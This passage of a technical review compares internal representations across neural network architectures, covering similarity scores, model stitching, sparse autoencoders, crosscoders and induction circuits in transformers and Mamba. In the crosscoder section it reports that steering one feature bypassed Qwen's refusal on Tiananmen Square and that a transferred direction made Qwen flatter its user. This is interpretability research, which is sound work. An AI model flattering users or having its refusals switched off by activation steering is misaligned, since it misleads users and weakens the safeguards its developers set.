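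*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) suggests why neighbours might match when distances do not. In its model, each input has a few attributes, and a network represents the input by adding up one direction per attribute. A crow shares "bird" and "flies" with a robin but only "flies" with a bat, so any good network should place the crow nearer the robin. But one network may represent "bird" twice as strongly as another, which changes the distances.

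They also question whether the extra similarity between wide models is purely accidental. In the 30 models they examined, attribute directions overlapped less in wider layers, which would let representations follow the shared attributes more closely.

### How fine is the agreement?

Agreement on neighbours can still be coarse. Among 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be only loosely related to it, because the set contains nothing closer. Among millions, an image model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. With k = 10, mKNN fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the comparison set grew from 1,024 to 15 million items. When k was instead 1% of the set, the score stayed stable. Like P and Q, the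 two models agreed about broad groups but not about the arrangement within them.

The original upward trend with ability also weakened in a test of 55 language models. Recent models did not follow the trend when ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, but they partly followed it on tests closer to ordinary text prediction.

Two models of the same modality agreed much better, with mKNN staying between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets. In another test, six language models ranked the distances between captions of the same kind of object almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The gap between images and text is therefore poor evidence that two language models differ. But the six language models were all transformers, so these results don't settle whether different architectures would agree as well.

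*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the conclusion that only local structure converges. CKA covers a wider range of distances than mKNN, but it also depends on the sizes of those distances, so either property could explain a difference between the scores. To separate the two, the paper compares minimum spanning trees, which join all the inputs with the shortest possible total length of links. The score is the share of links that two trees have in common.

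In P, the tree is a chain from dog 1 to dog 2, dog 3, car 1, car 2 and car 3. Q's tree has two of those five links, and R's has all five. Across the 204 pairs of image and language models, tree overlap was always above chance and generally rose with model size, as mKNN did.

The researchers then reduced the weight of any shared link whose length differed between the models. When a 10% difference in length removed about 60% of a link's weight, the neighbour score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%. The models therefore seem to group inputs similarly, both locally and globally, but differ in how far apart they place them.

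Shi and colleagues attribute these conflicting conclusions to differences in the strength of the tests. They reply that every spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour. Four of the five links in P's tree are nearest-neighbour links, as were about 88% of the links shared by the real models' trees. Tree overlap therefore mostly repeats mKNN with k = 1, so it is weak evidence of global agreement.

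They think at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found comes from the change of scale, because keeping k fixed in a larger set tests agreement over shorter distances. When they increased the number of images or captions from 256 to 16,384, each doubling lowered mKNN by about a third for pairs of image and language models and by 14% for pairs of image models. Pythia language models that differed only in seed lost less than 1%. The two accounts are largely compatible, since both treat a larger set as a finer test. The Pythia results show that networks can still agree on the finer test, at least when they share an architecture and training data.

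Shi and colleagues also found that the correction for chance can remove or reverse a trend. For example, if the best CKA rises from 0.40 for a small model to 0.50 for a larger one while the cut-off rises from 0.20 to 0.40, the corrected score falls from 0.25 to 0.17. The layers with the largest effective dimension determine the cut-off, but they may not be the ones that match best. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correlation between model size and CKA went from 0.68 before correction to −0.85 after it. In the Pythia family, it barely changed.

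When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, the correction did not reverse the CKA trend in any of the four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. Their results also depend on how they prepared the activations. The original study capped extreme values before scaling every representation to the same length. Without the cap, the BLOOMZ models' middle-layer trends reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mKNN.

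The best-supported conclusion is that capable image and language models agree well above chance on roughly which items are close together. It is unresolved whether they are converging on the same distances between items. None of these studies varied the architecture while keeping the data and objective fixed, so they can't show how likely two particular designs are to agree.

### Similar layers and different reasoning

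Even a reliable score would not show what a network uses a representation for. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) gives the example of a horse in poor light that triggers the same internal state as a dog. Researchers cannot tell from correlation alone whether the state stands for dogs or for anything that looks like a dog in poor light. The paper argues that they also need to know how later parts of the network use the state.

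In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) investigated this in 16 language models from eight families, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Most of their figures are averages over the 91 pairs among 14 of the models. They recorded activations at the last token of each problem, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a layer's activations whether the model would answer correctly. They treated the first layer where the probe beat chance as the start of the decision.

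| What they compared | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Layers before the decision stage | 0.875 |
| Layers after it | 0.274 |
| Untrained models | 0.864 |
| The same models after training | 0.612 |
| Problems that at most 4 of 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least 10 of 14 models solved | 0.830 |

Usama and Chang conclude that the models process their inputs alike but reason differently. CKA was higher on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same one (0.906). Mathematics was an exception to the pattern for difficulty, with higher similarity on the easier problems, perhaps because arithmetic allows fewer correct methods.

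The researchers also tested whether the models shared information about the correctness of their answers. A probe trained on one model predicted with 66% accuracy whether another would answer correctly. But removing the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5% of answers, and 5.5% in a larger test, so this information seemed to have little effect on the answers.

These findings are limited because the drop after the decision stage depends on where the probe places the boundary. Elsewhere, the paper reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Late layers also prepare the next token in each model's own vocabulary, so some of their divergence may reflect the form of the output instead of the reasoning behind it.

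The paper does not correct its CKA scores for chance, which matters because the set of hard problems had only 201 items, while the layers have more than a thousand units. It also reports a CKA of exactly 0.000 for the embedding layer, which turns tokens into activations before any processing, and attributes this score to the models' different vocabularies. But even unrelated layers would normally score above 0 by chance. If every prompt ended with the same token, its embedding would be identical across problems, leaving no variation to compare.

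The evidence about correctness is thin too. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, about three percentage points less than the probe. The first removal test used five problems, the only ones that all 14 models solved. The signal about whether an answer is right may also be separate from the information that produces the answer, so removing the signal might not change the answer.

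The comparison with untrained models is the most useful result for judging other studies. All the models are transformers and received the same problems, which was apparently enough to produce a CKA of 0.864 before training. A score of 0.612 after training is therefore not evidence that the models learned the same things. They may still have done so despite the drop, because training may have replaced an accidental similarity with a more meaningful one.

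### Controls for comparing two architectures

To test a forecast that, say, a transformer and a state space model will represent a task alike, researchers need to fix the inputs, the layers, the preparation of the activations and the passing score before they see any results. They also need several controls:

- **Different seeds.** Measure each architecture's own baseline with runs that differ only in seed, as for outputs and circuits.
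- **Untrained networks.** Compare the two architectures before training, on the same inputs and layers, to find out how much similarity their designs and the inputs produce without learning.
- **Shuffled inputs.** Repeat the whole analysis with broken pairings, including any search for the best layers. Because that search can distort a trend, also report layers chosen in advance, or use the debiased version of CKA, whose average chance level is zero.
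- **Several neighbourhood sizes.** Report k as a share of the number of inputs, and test both broad and fine neighbourhoods. Agreement at 1% of the set may disappear at 0.01%.
- **More than one kind of input.** Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agree more on common words than on rare ones, so a test set of common words could make two networks look more alike than they are on the full task.
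- **A test of function.** Because outputs and representations can come apart, as Braun and colleagues proved for linear networks, researchers also need to intervene, for example by stitching the early layers of one network to the late layers of the other and checking whether the combined network still works.

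## Stitching one network into another

Stitching tests whether the late layers of one network, the receiver, can do the task with input from the early layers of another, the donor.

### The procedure and its controls

1. Train both networks, then freeze their weights.
2. Choose layer i in the donor D and layer j in the receiver R.
3. Insert a small connecting layer s between them, and train only s.
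4. Measure the stitched network's error on test data, and subtract the error of the intact receiver. The difference is the stitching penalty.

As a formula, the stitched network is

F(x) = R_{>j}(s(D_{≤i}(x)))

where D_{≤i} is the donor up to and including layer i, and R_{>j} is the part of the receiver after layer j. A penalty of 0 means that the donor's early layers serve the receiver as well as its own do. A negative penalty means that they serve it better.

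The earlier networks A and C both output x1. C's hidden units hold x1 + 3x2 and x2, and A's readout uses only the first unit. If we connect C's hidden layer directly to A's readout, the input (0,5) gives 15 instead of 0. A connecting layer that subtracts three times the second unit from the first makes the output x1 again, so the penalty is 0.

With real networks the penalty is rarely 0, and it means little without controls. Suppose a receiver is 93% accurate, and we stitch three donors into it at two depths. These figures are invented:

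| Donor | Accuracy, early layer | Penalty | Accuracy, late layer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, different seed | 92% | 1 point | 92% | 1 point |
| Different architecture | 90% | 3 points | 89% | 4 points |
| Untrained network | 88% | 5 points | 35% | 58 points |

At the late layer, the different architecture does almost as well as the same architecture trained from another seed, and the connecting layer clearly could not have solved the task alone. At the early layer, a penalty of 3 points is nearly worthless as evidence, because the penalty is only 5 points with an untrained donor. An untrained early layer still passes on most of the image, and the connecting layer can undo much of the scrambling.

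A further control is to stitch the receiver to itself, which tests whether the connecting layer's trainable weights raise the accuracy on their own. If they do, a negative penalty with another donor doesn't prove that the donor is better.

### From image classifiers to language models

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 and called the resulting hybrids "Franken-CNNs", after the convolutional neural networks they joined. According to *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), the pairs included different architectures: the 8-layer AlexNet, the 16-layer VGG-16 and the 50-layer ResNet-50. Many of the hybrids came close to the accuracy of the original networks. Early layers could work in a hybrid even when they came from a network trained on a different task.

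Two groups took up the method independently in 2021. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak stitched pairs of image classifiers with the same architecture but different random seeds. Across several designs, including residual networks and a vision transformer, the penalty never exceeded 3 percentage points at any layer. Networks trained with labels also stitched well to networks trained without them, with penalties of up to 5 points. In one such comparison, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across the layers, though the penalty never exceeded 3 points. Bansal and colleagues warned that stitching different architectures together "can be tricky".

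Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, found much the same for three convolutional designs with different seeds. Their worst stitch, after the first layer of a ResNet-20, still kept 80% of the receiver's accuracy. They also stitched a network to itself while penalising CKA between the original and transformed activations. CKA fell below 0.7 but accuracy barely changed, so a receiver can stay accurate despite large changes in the geometry of its input.

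In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small ResNets with 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10 and stitched all 256 ordered pairs, from every block of the donor into every block of the receiver. A donor layer worked at almost any position in the receiver that was proportionally no deeper than its own. They had expected each layer to match only one or two layers at a similar depth.

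Of these experiments, the one by Kotama and colleagues joined the most different designs, a Pythia transformer and RWKV, a recurrent language model. Both have 32 layers. When the first 5 layers came from Pythia and the other 27 from RWKV, accuracy on multiple-choice questions was not significantly different from RWKV's own. The composed models were much worse at predicting words in Wikipedia text, which the connecting layer had not been trained on. The pair was also favourable, since the two models have the same tokenizer and width and largely the same pretraining data. Because 27 of the 32 layers were RWKV's own, the result is only weak evidence about whether the two designs do most of their computation in the same way.

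Stitching can fail even within one architecture. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that the usual ways of fitting a connecting layer often fail for large pretrained vision models, which are mostly transformers, and fail worst at shallow layers. The paper gets better results by fitting the layer so that the stitched model reproduces the receiver's final features. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) joined language models of different sizes from one family, and a linear connection did not recover the receiver's full performance.

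### Three choices that decide the result

Without a connecting layer, two networks that differ only in the order of their units would fail the test. But if the connecting layer were too powerful, every pair would pass, because the layer could learn the task itself. Bansal and colleagues found that a test that retrains the whole upper part of the network can fail to distinguish a trained donor from a random one.

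Most researchers use an affine map, which multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant. They apply the same map at every position in an image network and at every token in a transformer, so that it cannot move information between positions or tokens. Researchers can also restrict the map further. In the example of C and A, the two networks match under a rotation combined with rescaling, but not under a rotation alone or a reordering of the units. Whether they match therefore depends on which differences the researcher chooses to ignore.

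**Which layers to join.** In two runs of one architecture, layer 3 naturally pairs with layer 3, but different architectures have no obvious pairing, so researchers either match layers by relative depth or try every combination. As with CKA, anyone who reports only the best combination needs baselines that include the same search. Very early layers are a poor choice because untrained donors do well there. Very late layers are also a poor choice because the donor has nearly finished the task, so the connecting layer only has to pass on its answer.

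Task-loss matching trains the connecting layer to make the stitched network's answers correct. Direct matching instead trains it to bring the transformed activations as close as possible to those the receiver's own early layers produce on the same input, regardless of the stitched network's answers.

Task loss has the advantage of ignoring differences that don't affect the answer. Bansal and colleagues give the example of adding 1,000 random units to a representation, which lowers CKA even though a connecting layer can drop them. Direct matching treats all errors of the same size alike, even though a small error in one direction may change the receiver's answer and a large one in another may not. In Csiszárik and colleagues' tests, direct matching destroyed accuracy at several layers where task-loss matching succeeded. The advantage of direct matching is that it gives the connecting layer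 less room to produce the right answers without reproducing the receiver's activations.

### Activations the receiver never normally sees

Suppose one unit in a receiver is always close to 1 for dogs and −1 for cars, and the later layers classify the input as a dog whenever that unit is positive. A connecting layer that outputs 1,000 for dogs and −1,000 for cars leads to the right classification every time. Task-loss matching doesn't penalize these values, although the receiver never produces them itself. Direct matching would give them a very large error.

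Balogh and Jelasity (2024) showed in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* that real stitches do something like this. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers (ViTs) on CIFAR-10, then used each method to find the layer most similar to a given layer. The correct match is the layer itself within a single network, and the layer at the same depth between two networks trained from different seeds. The table gives the share of correct matches.

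| Method | ResNet, same network | ViT, same network | ResNet, two seeds | ViT, two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8% | 12.5% | 8% |

With task-loss matching, some other layer of the same ViT usually scored higher than the layer itself. To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each receiver layer to separate its normal activations from abnormal ones. For most pairs of layers, the detector distinguished stitched activations from normal ones almost perfectly, even though the stitched networks were accurate. This also explains much of what Hernandez and colleagues saw. They had suspected that their stitches were "hacking" the receiver but could not confirm it.

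Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching, followed by the usual accuracy measurement. When a stitch made this way was accurate, its activations also looked normal. They then compared the resulting scores with the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on each representation. Across three image datasets and both designs, the rank correlation was 0.86 to 0.92 when they degraded a representation step by step, and 0.89 to 0.98 when they compared layers at different depths.

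That is a good record, but the last column of the table is a reason for caution when comparing transformers. Direct matching found the corresponding layer in another ViT only 12% of the time, barely better than guessing. Neighbouring ViT layers may be so alike that no single layer is clearly the right match.

### Networks that use different cues

A stitch can also succeed when the two networks respond to different things in the input. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) gave each class of handwritten digit its own background colour, so that either shape or colour was enough to identify the class. They successfully stitched donors that had learned to use only colour into a receiver that had learned to use only shape. This worked at every layer, and the stitched networks were more accurate than the receiver alone.

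To rule out the possibility that the colour donors might still have passed on some information about shape, Smith and colleagues used images with a coloured background and no digit, and a receiver trained on grey digits. The receiver was 99% accurate on its own task. When stitched to the colour donor, it classified the coloured images with 100% accuracy.

They then replaced the donor with clusters of random numbers, one cluster per class, and fed these through a connecting layer into a network trained on ImageNet. When the clusters entered at the third block or later, the network classified at least 96.6% of them correctly, compared with 76% of real photographs on its original task. An ImageNet donor also worked in a network that classifies recordings of birdsong, but only when stitched in immediately before the final classifier.

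Smith and colleagues think the stitches work because the donor's activations fall into well-separated clusters, one for each class. The connecting layer only has to move each cluster to a place where the receiver gives the right label. An untrained donor usually has no such clusters, so stitching can fail with an untrained donor and succeed with a trained one even if the two trained networks share only the labels.

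The stitching test failed even in the first experiment, which followed the normal procedure on images that both networks could classify. That experiment is also the most realistic, because architectures with different inductive biases may rely on different cues when the data offer two, and a forecast needs to predict that difference. One could call the tests with coloured squares, noise and birdsong unfair, since the researchers fitted the connecting layer to a task the receiver had never learned.

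### Fitting the stitch on altered inputs

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a remedy that replaces the training images with synthetic ones. For each real image, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the donor's chosen layer responds almost exactly as it does to that image. They fit the connecting layer on the synthetic images, using the receiver's own response to each as the target, and then test the stitched network on ordinary images.

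The earlier case in which x1 and x2 are always equal shows why this helps. Suppose the donor's hidden layer holds only x1, and the receiver reads only x2. On the usual data, a stitch that passes on the donor's value is always right. Now make a synthetic version of the input (5,5). We start from noise, say (−2,3), and adjust x1 until the donor's activation is 5. x2 stays at 3, so the synthetic input is (5,3) and the receiver outputs 3. For (4,4), we might get (4,−1), and the receiver would output −1. The donor's activation no longer predicts the receiver's output, and if the noise averages 0, the connecting layer does best by always sending 0. On the real input (5,5), the stitched network then outputs 0 while the receiver outputs 5, which shows that the two networks use different cues.

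Athanasiadis and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18s with four donors: the receiver itself, a network with another seed, one first trained without labels, and one that relied on coloured pixels planted in the images to reveal the class. They measured how closely the stitched network's predictions agreed with the receiver's. With ordinary stitching, even the donor that relied on coloured pixels produced high agreement at the deep layers. When they used synthetic images instead, its agreement soon fell to chance, and agreement for the other donors fell in the expected order.

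Direct matching also failed on the pixel-reading donor when fitted on ordinary images, so it fixes abnormal activations but not the problem of different cues. The synthetic images don't help either if the target is the correct label, because the receiver's response to them is then not used.

In a second test, neither network had seen the planted pixels, but the connecting layer could learn to use them. Ordinary stitches learned to use the pixels, but stitches fitted on synthetic images used them much less, often hardly at all. The main findings also held for VGG-16 and vision transformers, though no single fitting target was best for every architecture.

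The method has had little testing outside these cases, and all the experiments used image classifiers. Nobody has an independent measure of how similar two networks are, so Athanasiadis and colleagues had to judge the scores by whether they looked sensible. The method is harder to apply to language models because words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted gradually.

### Why a stitch has to work in both directions

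Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, published in January, give the penalty a precise meaning. Usable information is the amount by which a representation improves the predictions of a limited class of predictors, such as linear ones. A representation may contain the answer in so tangled a form that none of it is usable. If one measures the penalty in cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, then

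usable information missing from the donor = max(0, stitched loss − receiver's loss)

More exactly, the left side is the information about the answer that the receiver's late layers can use from their own input but not from the donor's layer, given the permitted connecting layers. If the receiver's loss is 0.30 and the best stitched loss is 0.45, the donor's layer lacks 0.15 units of this information. If the best stitched loss is 0.25, it lacks none.

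A zero therefore means only that the donor has everything the receiver needs, and the donor may have much more. Bansal and colleagues found that the early layers of a wide network improved a narrow one, but not the reverse. Hernandez and colleagues found that their ResNets worked much better with layers stitched in from deeper positions than from shallower ones. Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models, always within one type of architecture, and often found a large difference between the two directions. For each direction, they divide the stitched accuracy by the receiver's accuracy, and they use the lower result as the pair's score.

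The language models that Kotama and colleagues joined do not match by this standard. The researchers built composed models in both directions, and none equalled Pythia's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

Stitching that succeeds in both directions shows that both networks keep the information needed for the answer, but not that they keep the same information about the input. Networks A and C stitch perfectly both ways. But if x1 and x2 are independent and vary equally, a linear map from C's hidden layer reproduces all of A's, while a map from A's reproduces only 1/11 of the variance in C's, because A has discarded x2. Almudévar and Ortega prove that representations that can reconstruct each other will also stitch, given suitable connecting layers, but that representations that stitch can't always reconstruct each other. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025)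 gives a related limit on the stitching error, which depends on how well the similarity tables of the two representations agree.

A two-way test does not solve the problem of colours and shapes either. On images where colour and shape always go together, both networks have full information about the label, and Smith and colleagues could stitch in either direction at some layers.

A more detailed task makes the test stricter. Almudévar and Ortega scored the same networks on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and on its 20 broader groups, and the scores on the broad groups were almost always at least as high. Two networks may both classify a picture as a fish but differ on whether it is a trout or a shark. Stitching on the finest distinctions the task allows is therefore safer for a forecast about two architectures.

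### From a good stitch to a shared mechanism

A good stitch shows that, at one point in the computation, a simple map can turn the donor's activations into something from which the receiver's late layers get the right answer. It doesn't show how the donor computed those activations. Sun and Toneva's hand-coded models, for example, used different methods to sort a list before checking it. Once both models have a sorted list, a stitch should work whichever methods they used. Halfway through the sorting, the partly ordered lists would differ, and an affine map could not easily finish the sorting. Stitches at many depths are therefore more informative than one, provided that the connecting layer isn't just passing on labels.

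A failed stitch is also ambiguous. Csiszárik and colleagues found that training can get stuck on a poor connecting layer when a better one exists, and that starting from the direct-matching solution usually avoids this. Balogh and Jelasity consider task-loss matching suitable for showing that two layers are not functionally similar, because it is so lenient, but a high penalty is evidence against a shared solution only if it persists across several attempts to fit the connecting layer.

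Researchers could use stitching to test a forecast that two networks will reach the same solution if they specified in advance the layers to join, the connecting layer, the fitting target and the largest acceptable penalty. The strictest available test would require stitching to succeed in both directions, on synthetic inputs, with a penalty close to that between two networks that differ only in random seed. Networks that passed would be much less likely to rely on different cues, but researchers would still have to examine their features and circuits to identify the steps each network carries out.

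## Comparing features and circuits across architectures

Comparing the steps that two networks carry out is difficult when the networks are built from different parts. Mamba has no attention heads, for example, so someone who finds an important head in a transformer cannot look for the same head in Mamba.

### Why single units are hard to match

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, because networks represent more features than they have units. Two networks can mix the same features differently. Suppose one unit in network A responds only to French text, while network B spreads its French feature over 100 units that also carry many other features. If French accounts for 1% of each unit's variance, no unit in B has a correlation above 0.1 with A's French unit, even though B represents French just as well.

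A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for the direction instead of the unit. It is a small network that learns from the activations x of one layer. It computes the strength of each feature i as

f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

and rebuilds x by adding up f_i d_i over all the features, where e_i and d_i are learned directions and b_i is a learned constant. Training reduces the reconstruction error plus a penalty on total feature strength, which keeps most features at zero on any one input. In the example, an SAE trained on B could learn French as one feature, whichever units it runs through.

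The procedure needs only activations, so it works on both transformers and state space models (SSMs). But each SAE produces its own list of features. *What, Where, and How* (2026) points out that nothing links an entry in one model's list to an entry in another's, so researchers still have to match the features.

### Matching features between Pythia and Mamba

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared the features of a transformer, Pythia-160M, with those of an SSM, Mamba-130M. The two models have the same width and tokenizer and were both trained on the Pile, a large collection of text, but Pythia has 12 layers and Mamba has 24. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the output of each layer, ran both models on a million tokens of web text, and recorded the strength of every feature at every token. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature, in any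 layer, whose strength correlated most closely with that of the Pythia feature.

The best correlations averaged 0.74. To interpret that number, Wang and colleagues repeated the search with a second Pythia model that differed only in its seed, and with a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia model.

| Where they looked for a match to each Pythia feature | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
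| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| A Pythia model with another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

A perfect match would score 1, so Mamba falls short by 0.26. In the baselines, retraining the SAEs alone lowers the score by 0.19, and retraining Pythia lowers it by another 0.05, which leaves about 0.02 attributable to the switch to Mamba. For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the match in Mamba was about as good as the match in the second Pythia. When the researchers compared single units instead of SAE features, they found almost no similarity between the two architectures.

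Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths. A feature in Pythia's layer 4 usually matched one around Mamba's layer 8. Repeating the comparison with the recurrent model RWKV gave similar results with slightly lower scores.

The comparison probably favours Mamba a little, because its 24 layers offer twice as many candidates as the second Pythia's 12. Wang and colleagues also did not use an untrained network as a control. An untrained network still passes on the identity of the current token, so it might supply good matches for features that respond to a single word.

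The features that matched best, with correlations near 1, mostly responded to one token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Most of the more complex features scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Two models may represent the same thing even when the score is lower. Suppose a feature in each model responds to expressions of friendship at the same two places in a long text, with strengths of 3 and 1 in one model and 1 and 3 in the other, and both features are 0 everywhere else. Their correlation is only about 0.6.

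Complex features also matched less well between the two Pythia models, so subtracting each feature's score in the second Pythia from its score in Mamba removes much of the effect of complexity. Features below about 0.2 mostly had no recognisable meaning.

### How much depends on the autoencoder

The largest loss in the table comes from the SAEs, and other SAEs can be much less repeatable. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. Just 30% of the features recurred. SAEs that use ReLU and a penalty on the features' total strength, like those Wang and colleagues used, were more stable than the newer TopK type, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features.

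Features that fail to recur may matter less than those that do. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. Unstable features have little effect individually, but together they often reflect a small subspace that does recur, which different SAEs divide into different directions. A Pythia feature without a match in Mamba may therefore belong to a subspace that both models have.

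A match rate can be misleading without baselines. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (September 2026), for example, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues compared the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They scored each pair of features by dividing the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was, and concluded that 99.98% of Mamba's features were strongly aligned with a feature in Pythia.

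Features counted as "aligned" if they scored above 0.35. Two features that were each active on 100 tokens would pass if they shared 52 of those tokens. The best scores for all 12,288 Mamba features lay between 0.23 and 0.41, and the researchers chose the cut-off after seeing that range. They did not compare the scores with those from a second seed or random pairs. Two unrelated features that were each active on 52% of tokens would score 0.35 by chance, so the cut-off means little unless we know how often the features are active. Pythia's SAE was also 2.7 times as large as Mamba's, which gave each Mamba feature more chances of a match. The paper adds little to the case that Wang and colleagues made.

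### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder learns a single list of features for both models, which avoids having to match separate lists. It reads the activations of both models on the same text, computes one strength for each feature, and uses those strengths to rebuild both sets of activations. Each feature has one direction in model A and another in model B, so the two models can have different widths. If a feature's direction in B has almost zero length, the feature belongs to A alone.

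Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss features that exist in only one model, because training favors shared features, which help to reconstruct both models' activations. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) therefore reserved some features for each model and prevented them from contributing to the other's reconstruction. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek version of Qwen3-8B.

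One of the features reserved for Qwen was for alignment with Chinese Communist Party positions. Strengthening it made Qwen produce propaganda, and weakening it made Qwen answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refused. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, and GPT-OSS had one that controlled its refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

The shared features also passed a causal test. The researchers took a direction that causes Llama to flatter its user, found the shared features closest to it, and used those features to build a direction for Qwen. Adding this direction to Qwen's activations caused Qwen to flatter its user in much the same way.

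A crosscoder of this kind cannot measure how similar two models are, because the researchers chose beforehand how many features to reserve, usually 5%. Most of the reserved features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and some of the interesting ones appeared with only some seeds. A reserved feature implies only that the other model has no equivalent direction, and that model may still have the concept.

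All four models are transformers. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) applies a crosscoder to a mixture-of-experts model and a dense one, which uses all its weights for every token. It finds far fewer features specific to the mixture-of-experts model than to the dense one, but does not yet examine what those features mean.

### An induction circuit in a transformer

Two models can have the same features and still combine them differently, so researchers also compare circuits. The best-studied one is the induction circuit, which continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If a text contains "Harry Potter waved" and later "Harry" again, the circuit predicts "Potter". In a transformer it works like this:

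1. In an early layer, an attention head at "Potter" attends to the token before it and adds the information "preceded by Harry" to Potter's record.
2. In a later layer, a second head, called the induction head, starts from the new "Harry" and looks for a record marked "preceded by Harry". It finds the one at "Potter".
3. The induction head copies "Potter" forward, which raises the probability of "Potter" as the next token.

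*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why this takes two layers. At the start, the record at "Potter" contains nothing about "Harry", so a search from the second "Harry" would find no match. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the early head as supplying that information through the key at "Potter".

### The same task in Mamba

Mamba has to do this without attention heads. Each layer contains a short convolution, which combines the current token with the three before it, and an SSM state, which carries information over longer distances.

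Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the circuit. They ran Mamba on a sequence and on a copy in which another token replaced "Potter". They then moved one component's activation from the altered run into the original run, let the change reach the output only along chosen paths, and measured how much the score for "Potter" fell. Replacing the state in layer 17 lowered it by 8 to 10 points. A fall of 9 points divides the odds of "Potter" against any other token by about 8,000. Layer 20 had a small effect, and the other layers had less.

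Tracing backwards from layer 17 showed that the information entered the state at "waved", one token after "Potter". Replacing the state's input at "waved" lowered the score by 9 to 17 points, while replacing it at "Harry" or "Potter" had almost no effect. The convolution at "waved" mixes in both "Harry" and "Potter", so it can write the pair into the state together. When "Harry" appears again, the layer retrieves "Potter" from the state.

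The delay is puzzling because the convolution at "Potter" already covers both words and could have written them there. Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one motif and don't know why it arises. They saw it again when Mamba completed sentences like the one about John and Mary, where each name entered the state one token late.

### Testing where the information is

In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) found the same delay in small models they trained themselves. In their task, the model receives pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9", then a key such as C, and must answer 3.

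They compared the designs with an interchange intervention, which swaps an activation from one run into another. They first replaced the key C in the list with another letter, which removes the information needed for the answer. They then restored the original activation at a single position, between the first and second layers, and checked whether the model gave the right answer again. If restoring the activation at the 3 recovers the answer, the first layer must have stored the key there. If restoring it at the final C recovers the answer, the first layer must already have retrieved the answer.

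The table gives the probability of the correct answer, as a percentage, for the widest models. Based is a recurrent design that alternates short convolutions with a simplified form of attention.

| | Transformer | Based | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 100.0 | 98.5 | 90.3 |
| Key replaced | 4.8 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Restored at the key in the list | 5.3 | 8.3 | 5.3 |
| Restored at its value | 100.0 | 98.5 | 5.4 |
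| Restored at the final key | 4.3 | 7.1 | 90.3 |

The transformer and Based store the key at its value and retrieve it in a later layer, while Mamba does everything in one layer. Arora and colleagues found that in nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task, that layer's convolution moved the key's information to the token after the value. Wang and colleagues found the same shift in a model trained on ordinary text.

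Mamba could not learn the task without the convolution. But on a related task, in which a key and its value need not be adjacent, Mamba without convolutions learned a two-layer induction circuit like a transformer's. The circuit a network learns therefore depends on both its available components and the task.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in transformers. Models with a built-in copying component had four induction heads in one test, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and they copied better. If a design includes an easy way to do one step of a task, a forecaster can reasonably expect the network to use it.

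### What kind of sameness this is

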